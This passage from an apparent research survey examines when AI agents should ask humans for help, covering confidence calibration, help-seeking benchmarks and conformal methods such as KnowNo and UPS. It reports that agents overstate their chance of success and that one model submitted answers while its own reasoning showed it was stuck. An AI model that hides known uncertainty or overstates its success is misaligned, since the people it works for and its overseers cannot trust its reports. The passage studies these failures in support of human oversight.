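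The kind of help an uncertain agent needs depends on why it is uncertain. One sentence from the user can clear up an ambiguous instruction, but if the agent lacks a skill, an explanation may not help and someone else has to do the work. Lin and colleagues classify an unclear instruction as aleatoric uncertainty, presumably because no amount of training data would reveal what the user meant. Ignoring aleatoric uncertainty helped UNISafe when a robot was pulling blocks from a stack, but a language agent that did the same would miss the cases where a question helps most. Yet according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), most methods for multi-step reasoning leave out ambiguity in the request.

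### Can confidence predict a failed run?

Bouchard and Chauhan compared the signals on 478 tool-use tasks, including simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Five models, mostly small ones, ran each task once, plus three more times to measure agreement.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
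| Model's assessment of its own run | One call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three runs, six comparisons | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement on the actions taken | Three runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | Three runs, three calls | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The averages overstate how well the signals work, because they use whichever version of each signal did best for each model and set of tasks. Token probabilities were especially sensitive to the version used. For one model on the telecoms tasks, averaging them over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first step gave 0.23.

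All of these scores are computed from finished runs, which is too late to trigger a takeover. An agent also can't run a task three more times on a customer's real account. When Bouchard and Chauhan resampled only the next action, as in the example with the old reports, AUROC reached at most 0.59 in a test of one model on the airline tasks. They warn against using any of these signals as a safety gate without first validating it for the specific model and domain.

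More capable models misjudge their work too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. During and after each run, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Predicted three quarters of the way through | Predicted after the run |
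|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The agent's confidence fell during the runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A trigger that fired when confidence dropped below 50% would mostly have measured how long the agent had been working.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat, cutting the share of failed tasks that received a confident prediction of success from 72% to 45%. Consulting several models would have helped less. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a calibrator on features of the whole run, which requires past runs with known outcomes.

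### Benchmarks of asking for help

A badly calibrated agent could still ask good questions, so researchers also test directly whether agents do. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a request might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. The agent can question a simulated human, which reveals a missing piece only if the agent asks about it specifically.

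Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Ask-F1, the benchmark's main score, is their harmonic mean, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If it finds 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%. The results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each, were:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
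|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask.

Low recall is enough to explain these results. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it finds all four gaps of a typical task in about 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to Claude's 39.3%.

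The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. In 45% of the failures the researchers attributed to alignment, however, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An external trigger that monitored the reasoning could have caught those cases, but it would have had little evidence to use with the GPT models. Every task in the benchmark has gaps, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents interrupt people when nothing is missing.

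Training can improve the decision to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Both recall and precision improved on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than which database terms tend to be vague.

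*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the kind of gap in a task's instructions matters. It includes seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, context or constraint is either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran the tasks in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 20,160 runs in total.

| Version | Completed | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
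|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that hasn't been given a goal tends to get stuck, which makes the problem visible. But an agent that hasn't been told a data source is off limits can break that rule and still finish the job smoothly. A real user would have to deal with the result, even if it seems harsh to mark the agent down for breaking a rule it never saw.

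Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with the result from complete instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. With one harness, they asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

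*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports similar behaviour in tests with shortened or contradictory instructions. In some of the failures its researchers inspected, the agent could have asked for the missing sorting rule but picked a box instead.

### KnowNo and conformal help requests

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the first method to use conformal prediction to decide when a language-model planner should ask for help. In the paper's example, a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

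1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability. Because each option is now a single token, its length and wording matter much less.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the human to choose.

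With a cut-off of 20%, the agent would ask a question if the probabilities were 55% for the plastic bowl and 35% for the metal one, but not if they were 85% and 10%.

To set the cut-off, people label the correct option in 400 scenarios, and each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. For a target of 85%, the basic rule takes the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 20%. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter level so they can reuse the same calibration data.

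A conformal threshold calibrated on successful robot runs limits false alarms. KnowNo's threshold instead limits how often the correct option is missing from the options it keeps, and so how often the robot makes a mistake without asking. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

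For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration run by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole task without multiplying the confidences of separate steps. In 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, a real robot arm sorted food according to a person's partly stated preferences. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, while a simpler rule with about the same success rate asked in 72% of steps and every trial. KnowNo saved the person some effort, but they still had to stay close by in this task, which was designed to be ambiguous.

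The guarantee assumes that the robot sees its surroundings correctly, can carry out whatever it chooses and gets a truthful answer. Asking for help with a plan doesn't prevent errors in carrying it out. In a kitchen test, KnowNo's plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%.

### Acting, asking or learning

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address the missing-skill problem with a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS). The robot's policy proposes ten action sequences, and a world model predicts what the camera would see after each. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, and another compares the descriptions with the user's instruction. The list of options also includes "none of the above". The robot's response depends on which options remain after conformal calibration:

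- If a single action remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, the robot asks a question in words.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take the controls and correct it. The corrections then train a small network that adjusts the policy's actions.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the method on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. They also changed how the model arrives at its probabilities. Suppose a user wants a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. If asked directly, the model tends to approve them. Under UPS, it first lists what the user might mean, including the possibility that the user is left-handed. None of the proposals would suit a left-handed user, so the model assigns some probability to "none of the above".

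They tested the method on one simulated task, placing a nut on a peg, and two tasks with a real robot arm, putting a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes. The cup results below come from 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones.

| System | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Steering without calibration | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% |
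| UPS after training on corrections | 90% | 80% |
| Policy trained on HG-DAgger corrections | 50% | 55% |
| Policy trained on EnsembleDAgger corrections | 40% | 50% |

In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to step in. UPS needed less intervention than either alternative:

| Share of steps with human input | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
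| Block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut | 6% | 20% | 27% |

These figures count a question as one step, although an interruption probably burdens a person more than that. They also leave out the time a person must spend watching the robot under HG-DAgger but not under UPS.

The detailed cup results are less reassuring about UPS as a takeover trigger. Before training on the corrections, the robot chose a wrong action in 3 of 40 trials and rightly asked for a correction in 6. After training, it was more capable overall, but it chose a wrong action in 6 trials and never asked for a correction. The numbers are small, and Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after training, but a designer should track failures where the robot doesn't ask for help separately from the success rate.

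The method also assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of those predictions are correct. It would fail on Cao and Bansal's black ice, because the world model would confidently predict the wrong outcome.

### Confidence and irreversible actions

A confidence signal can work in an unfamiliar environment without equations, logs or a list of outcomes, but it doesn't show whether an action can be undone. If six of ten samples move a file and four delete it, the entropy is the same as if six name the file "draft" and four name it "notes".

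Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely an error is and how serious it would be. Suppose a question takes the user one minute to answer. If a wrongly archived file takes five minutes to restore, the agent should ask when the chance of an error is above 20%. If a wrongly deleted file takes ten hours to recreate, it should ask when the chance is above 0.17%. Confidence signals might be accurate enough for the first threshold after careful calibration, but nothing in these studies suggests that they are accurate enough for the second. The household agents were about 85% confident when they made their first mistake. A conformal cut-off for an error rate of 0.17% would need at least 599 labelled scenarios, and with an overconfident model it would probably keep so many options that the agent would ask almost every time.

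For irreversible actions, the trigger therefore needs information about consequences from another source, such as the facts Baheri and Wei's filter uses to determine when to block a call or HALT.
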